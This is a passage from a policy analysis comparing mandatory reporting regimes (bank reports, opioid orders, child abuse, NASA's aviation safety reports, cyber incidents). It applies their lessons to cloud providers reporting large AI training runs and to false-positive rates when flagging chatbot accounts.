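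The strength of the conflict depends on what happens after a report. Banks keep most of the customers they file currency reports on. A cloud provider could keep its customers too if reports on training runs were routine and its competitors also had to file them. But under the November 2026 chip rule, an operator that exceeds the limit for Chinese companies needs a licence, which the government may refuse. That resembles the wholesalers' duty not to ship suspicious orders. The operator can't change the limit, but it has a financial reason to decide that two data centres are not linked or that a customer's parent company is not Chinese.

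Higher penalties could offset some of this, but they work only if the regulator can discover what a provider left out. The DEA had a separate record of pharmacies' purchases, though it was slow to use it. There is no comparable record of who rents AI chips from whom, so a cloud regulator would have to look for unreported customers in the provider's own files.

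## How the design of a duty changes what is reported

Reporting duties differ in so many ways that comparing two of them rarely shows the effect of any single design choice. Banks file far more reports than drug wholesalers, for example, but a bank also seldom loses a sale by filing. Child-abuse reporting in the United States is easier to study because states write their own laws and change them at different times. American aviation has an unusual system in which pilots report their own mistakes to an agency that can't punish them.

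| Duty | Who reports to whom | Trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign training runs, US proposal of 2024 | Cloud providers to the Department of Commerce | Knowledge that a deal could produce a large, dangerous model | Never took effect |
| Rented AI chips, US rule of November 2026 | Suppliers to the export bureau for some shipments; other records stay in their files | Shipments to American firms in certain countries; a licence above 12 million TPP | Too new to measure |
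| Threats to life, EU | Hosting services to the police | Suspicion of a crime | The law leaves the list of offences open |
| Threats to life, Canadian bill | Chatbot companies and social networks to the police | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk | Not yet law in September 2026 |
| Dangerous patients, US states | Therapists to victims or police | A serious threat | Homicides 5% higher under compulsory laws, on one doubtful estimate |
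| Child sexual abuse material, US | Online platforms to NCMEC | Actual knowledge | Five companies sent over 75% of the 2025 reports |
| Cyber incidents, India | Companies to CERT-In | 20 types of incident | 15 organisations known to have met the six-hour limit |
| Cyber incidents, EU | Companies to national authorities | A significant outage, loss or attack | Engineers can check most of the tests |
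| Cyber incidents, US infrastructure | Companies to CISA | A serious incident or a ransom payment | Rule unfinished in September 2026 |
| Cyber incidents, US listed companies | Companies to investors | A material incident | Some disclosed incidents that had not proved material |
| Privacy breaches, UK | Organisations to the privacy regulator | Any likely risk to people | Over 82% of closed cases needed no action |
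| Large cash payments, US | Banks to FinCEN | More than $10,000 | 21.5 million reports in 2025 |
| Suspicious payments, US | Banks to FinCEN | Reason to suspect | 4.8 million reports in 2025 |
| Tax arrangements, EU | Advisers to tax authorities | Listed features | Officials used 8 of 50 sampled reports |
| Tax transactions, US | Taxpayers and advisers to the IRS | Five listed kinds | Cautious taxpayers have a reason to over-disclose |
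| Opioid orders, US | Wholesalers to the DEA | Unusual size, frequency or pattern | One McKesson centre reported 16 of 1.6 million orders |
| Drug side effects | Doctors to drug regulators, often voluntarily | Suspected harm | 94% unreported in the median study |
| Child abuse, US states | Professionals, or all adults, to child-protection agencies | Suspicion | In Pennsylvania, 72% more children after a reform |
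| Aviation safety, US | Pilots and others to NASA, voluntarily | Any hazard or mistake | Over 1.5 million reports since 1976 |

### A measurable trigger or a judgement

American banks offer the cleanest comparison because they send both suspicious activity reports and cash reports to the same bureau. Per report filed, suspicious activity reports lead to over 40 times as many tax investigations as cash reports. The bank's judgement evidently makes reports more useful to investigators, though this figure covers only one agency's investigations. Part of the difference may also come from the written explanation in a suspicious activity report, which a cash report lacks.

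Relying on judgement is a problem because people judge the same facts differently. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared doctors in the United States, who must report suspected abuse, with doctors in Germany, who need not. They concluded that inconsistencies in doctors' own thresholds for suspicion influenced reporting more than the law did. They relied on survey answers rather than actual reports, but the result fits the opioid case, where two DEA officials read the same wholesaler's files and reached opposite conclusions.

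Reporters still need to use judgement when a duty lists the features that trigger a report. German tax advisers filed 26 times as many reports as French ones under the same EU list. A numerical threshold leaves less to argue about, as long as the reporter can't choose it, as McKesson could when it set limits for the pharmacies it supplied.

A fixed trigger can also increase the number of reports even if the underlying problem hasn't changed. In the United States, child welfare investigations that begin with a report from medical staff have been rising, especially for infants. *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* notes one suggested cause, a 2016 law that required states to begin reporting infants exposed to drugs before birth.

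A duty can use a measurable trigger to decide whom to examine and leave the decision to report to judgement. Hospitals can do this with injured children. *Protocolized abuse screening to decrease provider bias* describes an approach in which staff follow a fixed protocol instead of deciding for themselves when to look for abuse. A cloud provider could similarly question every customer who uses more than a certain number of chips and report only those whose answers don't match its own readings.

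### Who has to report

In 18 American states, every adult must report suspected child abuse. In the others, the duty falls on doctors, teachers and other listed professionals. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared the two groups of states, using data on 204,414 children named in physical-abuse reports in 2013. Neither the rate of reports nor the rate of confirmed reports differed. But where everyone had the duty, members of the public were more likely to report, and investigators were less likely to confirm a given report. The difference in confirmation was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for those from professionals.

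Other comparisons of American states and counties disagree. Palusci and Vandervort (2014), in *Universal reporting laws and child maltreatment report rates in large U.S. counties*, found more confirmed reports where all adults had to report, but only for neglect. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) found no overall link in 2019 between universal reporting laws and the share of reports that investigators confirmed. States that adopt a universal duty may define abuse differently or have investigators who confirm it more readily, so none of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the duty itself.

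After Western Australia made certain professionals report suspected child sexual abuse, their reports rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, according to *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification* (2016). Confirmed cases roughly doubled, from 160 to 327.

In 2014, after a scandal over a university football coach who had abused boys for years while colleagues kept quiet, Pennsylvania required many more professionals and volunteers to report child abuse, broadened the definition of abuse and raised the penalties. ProPublica and NBC News found that nearly 200,000 children came under investigation in the next five years, 72% more than in the previous five. Investigators confirmed about 6,000 more cases, but dismissed the allegations for roughly nine in ten of the children.

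These figures imply about 84,000 extra investigations in Pennsylvania, or 14 for each extra confirmed case. Western Australia had about 11 extra reports for each extra confirmed case. The wider duties therefore helped identify children who had been missed under the old ones, but the extra investigations and reports led to a confirmed case much less often than before, when roughly one in eight Pennsylvania investigations and one in four Western Australian reports did.

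The extra work seems not to have helped with sexual abuse, which was the reason for Pennsylvania's reform. Investigations rose by 42%, but the number of confirmed victims barely changed, from 10,410 to 10,399.

The choice of new reporters seems to matter. *Effects of Clergy Reporting Laws on Child Maltreatment Report Rates* (Vandervort and Palusci, 2014) cites a 1989 study of New South Wales, where teachers sent many more reports after the state added school staff to its list, with no fall in the share that investigators verified. *Does changing mandated reporting laws improve child maltreatment reporting* (Palusci, Vandervort and Lewis, 2016) found that counties in American states that changed their clergy laws had larger increases in total reports but fewer confirmed ones. A likely reason for the difference is that teachers see the same children every day, while many states let clergy keep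 what they hear in confidence.

People who are well placed to notice a problem can still fail to report it. According to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, investigators are most likely to confirm reports from doctors, yet doctors often don't report. *Child physical abuse* describes a 2019 survey of Finnish dental staff in which half had at some time suspected abuse or neglect, but only 27% had ever made a referral to child welfare services.

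Resellers of computing power are in a similar position to the teachers because they know who the customers are. A data-centre operator that supplies only the building would have little information to add.

### Penalties for missing a report and for sending a useless one

Pennsylvania's heavier penalties, which now reach ten years in prison, produced defensive reports. Haven Evans, who worked at the state's hotline centre in 2015, told ProPublica that many callers admitted they were reporting because of the new law and its penalties. Some hotline workers heard from callers who didn't really believe a child was in danger. These accounts are good evidence of defensive reporting, but they don't show how much of the increase it explains, because the state changed the definition of abuse and who had to report it at the same time.

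Almost all the legal risk comes from failing to report. About 49 states punish professionals who knowingly fail to report, according to the federal Children's Bureau. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting* (2019) explains that states may also punish people who knowingly make false reports, but those penalties don't apply to someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion. Banks face the same imbalance, and the "crying wolf" model predicts that it leads to too many reports.

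The effect of a penalty's size is still uncertain. Martinez and Ball, of Child Trends, write that little is known about the effects of penalties for not reporting child abuse. The main contrary result comes from Italy, where banks reported more after inspections without a significant fall in the share of high-risk reports. By contrast, McKesson's 2008 settlement did little to make its Colorado centre report.

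Part of the explanation may be what the authority punishes. Italian inspectors examined how a bank looked for suspicious transactions, so a bank could satisfy them by searching more thoroughly. A Pennsylvania teacher who fears prosecution for failing to report one abused child can protect herself only by making a report about every child who worries her.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

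After an airline crash in 1974, investigators found that the parties in American aviation were not sharing enough information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report hazards and mistakes. It decided that they would report more freely to someone other than their regulator, so it arranged for NASA to receive the reports.

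Under the procedure in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who strays from her assigned altitude by mistake can describe what happened on a form with a detachable strip that carries her name. NASA stamps the strip, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. NASA then removes anything else that could identify her from the report and passes urgent safety information to the FAA, which has promised not to ask for the original or use the report against her.

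The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source and find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported to NASA within ten days. The protection covers only inadvertent violations by pilots whom the FAA has not found in violation in the past five years. It excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents without removing the names.

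NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received over 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training website. The total shows that people are willing to use the system, but not how many hazards go unreported, and there is no comparable group of pilots who had to report to the FAA. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, pilots often file to obtain protection from penalties. Pilots who file to protect themselves are still describing something that happened to them, whereas a bank that files for the same reason may be describing an innocent customer.

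Too much protection can also weaken enforcement. In the 1970s the program offered much broader immunity, and the FAA complained that it could no longer enforce its rules properly.

This design would suit AI companies' reports about themselves. A developer whose agent has broken into someone else's computers, or a cloud provider that discovers it has missed a large training run, has a reason to keep quiet, and a limited waiver would encourage it to report. Such a company can already voluntarily disclose a violation of the export rules, but only to the bureau that would punish it. The design suits reports on customers less well, because the provider has usually done nothing wrong and so gains little from a waiver, and because the authority needs the customer's name, which NASA would delete.

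### Deadlines, forms and replies

Short deadlines have a poor record, though no case isolates their effect. Few Indian organisations are known to have met the country's six-hour limit, and some American listed companies disclosed cyberattacks before they knew whether the attacks mattered. The EU's staged cyber reports seem a better compromise, because an authority gets a warning within a day without waiting for the company to understand the attack. Pilots, by contrast, get ten days to file a single report. Early reports contain more errors, so they are worth requiring only if someone will act on them at once.

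The evidence on forms is more direct, because it is easy to trace a fact missing from a report to a box missing from the form. The EU's tax authorities, the CyberTipline and the DEA all accepted reports that lacked facts investigators needed, such as where an image came from or why an order looked suspicious. NASA has separate forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, so each form can cover what that reporter is likely to know. A cloud regulator could also use separate forms for chip suppliers, cloud providers and model hosts.

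Replies to reporters probably help most when they are about the reporter's own cases. British organisations that phoned the privacy regulator often learned that they had nothing to report. The educational visits to Portuguese doctors also worked, but only for a time.

The evidence for general training is weaker. Child Trends found no overall link between state laws that require training and the share of child-abuse reports that investigators confirmed. In a Finnish survey, dental staff with some training were about three times as likely as those with none to have told the police about physical abuse, but only 11 respondents had done so, and the difference could be due to chance.

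### Several recipients and several providers

A report can get lost when there are too many places to send it, as happened at the DEA's local offices. The EU's proposed single entry point for cyber and privacy reports might prevent this, but there are no results yet. A single recipient does not have to handle everything itself. In aviation, NASA receives the reports, and the FAA, accident investigators or prosecutors act on them.

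Each reporter sees only part of a customer's activity. Sharing suspicions has done little to solve this problem, since American banks seldom mention such sharing in their reports. Opioid wholesalers found pooled sales data more promising, though GAO's review did not show whether the data led them to report more pharmacies.

A regulator can add up computing power as easily as doses of a drug. Suppose a company rents 400 H100 chips from each of five cloud providers, and each provider sends the regulator a quarterly list of customers renting more than 300. From these lists, the regulator can see that the company has 2,000. It could then question the company directly, without telling any provider what its competitors had sold. But if the company rents through five subsidiaries with different names, the regulator will find the total only if the providers have correctly identified the parent.

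### Who pays

Companies pay to find and describe the cases they report, but someone else pays to read the reports. The survey of 19 large American banks implies that the banks spent roughly $3,750 on monitoring for each suspicious activity report they filed. Such costs burden small firms most. A company can pass them on to its customers, or avoid them by dropping customers who set off too many alerts.

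A reporting duty can generate more reports than the recipient can handle if nobody funds the extra work. Pennsylvania lawmakers provided no extra money for the reports their reform would generate, despite warnings from county officials. In early 2015, state officials estimated that four in ten callers to the hotline hung up before reaching anyone. The state later added staff and better equipment.

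Critics think the overload also made children less safe. The number of Pennsylvania children who died or nearly died from abuse rose from 96 in 2014 to 194 in 2021. This increase is weak evidence about the effects of reporting, because officials say they now document severe cases more carefully, and the fentanyl epidemic began to strain the system during the same years.

Takáts suggested charging companies a fee per report, which would make them bear some of the cost of reading the reports. Such a fee would be least suitable where companies already report too little.

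### Fifty true cases among a million accounts

Suppose a model host has one million accounts, 50 of which belong to people planning serious violence. An automatic test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 45 true cases and about 10,000 false ones. Only about one flag in 223 is right, even though the test classifies 99% of accounts correctly.

For at least half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than 45 accounts, or about one in 22,000. Expecting so few errors would be optimistic, because chatbot conversations are full of fiction, jokes and anger.

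The alternative is to have people review the flags. Suppose each review keeps 90% of the true cases and wrongly keeps 5% of the false ones:

| Stage | True cases left | False cases left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 50 | 999,950 | 1 in 20,000 |
| After the automatic test | 45 | 10,000 | 1 in 223 |
| After one review | About 40 | 500 | 1 in 13 |
| After a second review | About 36 | 25 | 3 in 5 |

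At ten minutes per flag, the first review would take one employee about 42 working weeks. If the company instead sent every flag to the police and an officer spent two hours on each, the work would take one officer about ten years. Review by the company therefore takes much less time than it saves, and it keeps thousands of innocent people out of police files. ProPublica's account of Pennsylvania suggests that unfounded reports can also harm the people they concern, since caseworkers inspected families' homes and questioned their children before dismissing the allegations.

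Review also causes some cases to be missed. After two rounds, the company has wrongly discarded nine of the 45 people it originally found. The table also assumes the reviewers make independent mistakes. If they all see the same short extract from a conversation, a novelist's violent scene may mislead the second reviewer for the same reason it misled the first. Reviewers need new information, such as the rest of the conversation, to do much better than the machine.

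The order of the steps matters as well. Amazon sent its unreviewed matches first, then had to withdraw nearly all of them.

A cloud provider looking for large training runs has an easier task because it can ignore nearly all its customers. If only 200 rent enough chips and 20 of those are training large models, the same test produces 18 true flags and about two false ones. A larger share of the flags are correct because one in ten of these customers is a true case, instead of one in 20,000.

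### Three designs for AI cloud providers

A government could make cloud providers report automatically when a customer's computing power passes a threshold, report whenever they suspect something, or keep customer records and disclose them on request. Each design would reveal different customers:

| Customer | Automatic report | Suspicion report | Records on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer openly training a very large model | Revealed | Probably not revealed, since nothing looks wrong | Revealed only if an authority asks |
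| A developer splitting the same run between two providers | Missed, unless someone adds up smaller amounts | Revealed only if a provider notices | Revealed only if an authority asks both |
| A weather service with an enormous cluster | Reported needlessly | Reported only if the provider misreads its work | Not reported |
| A criminal gang renting a few servers under a false name | Missed | Possibly revealed | A false name, with payment and access logs |

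Automatic reports appeal to people mainly worried about the most powerful models. Heim and colleagues suggested that regulators might want them for very large training runs. BSA, the software trade association, asked the Commerce Department for a computing threshold, which would give providers certainty. A provider could do most of the reporting work using its billing records, and because the reports would be routine, filing one would not imply that the customer had done anything wrong.

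An automatic rule would most likely fail just below its threshold, because customers can avoid being reported by splitting their work. The threshold may also become too high if developers learn to train equally capable models with, say, a tenth of the computing power. Lowering it would produce more reports on weather services and other users the regulator doesn't need to know about.

Suspicion reports suit governments that care about what customers intend. The Canadian government favours similar reports for threats on chatbots. Commerce's 2024 proposal also relied heavily on the provider's judgement. Of the three designs, only this one gives a provider a reason to report a small customer unknown to the authorities.

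This design also has the worst record elsewhere. A cautious provider would probably report too much, as the Cato Institute predicts for AI labs. A provider that depends on a few large contracts might report too little. Both could happen under the same law, as they did among American banks. Cloud providers would also have less information than banks, because they would have to guess from traffic and power use much of what a bank's staff can see in a payment.

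Heim and colleagues thought record-keeping would be enough in many cases, and many commenters favoured it when the US Department of Commerce consulted the industry in 2021. India already requires it. California's legislature passed a version for large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed the bill. Record-keeping also avoids the conflict that the other two designs have with the US Stored Communications Act.

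Privacy groups and small providers still object to the cost of checking every customer and the risk of storing so many identity documents. Limiting the checks to customers who rent a large number of chips would reduce both problems, but a gang that rents only a few servers would then go unchecked.

The more serious weakness of records is that an authority has to ask for them. It could send a suspect's name to every provider at once, as FinCEN does with banks, and learn within days which of them rent chips to that suspect. But if nobody thinks to ask about a developer, it could finish its training run before any authority sees the provider's records, even if they are complete and accurate.
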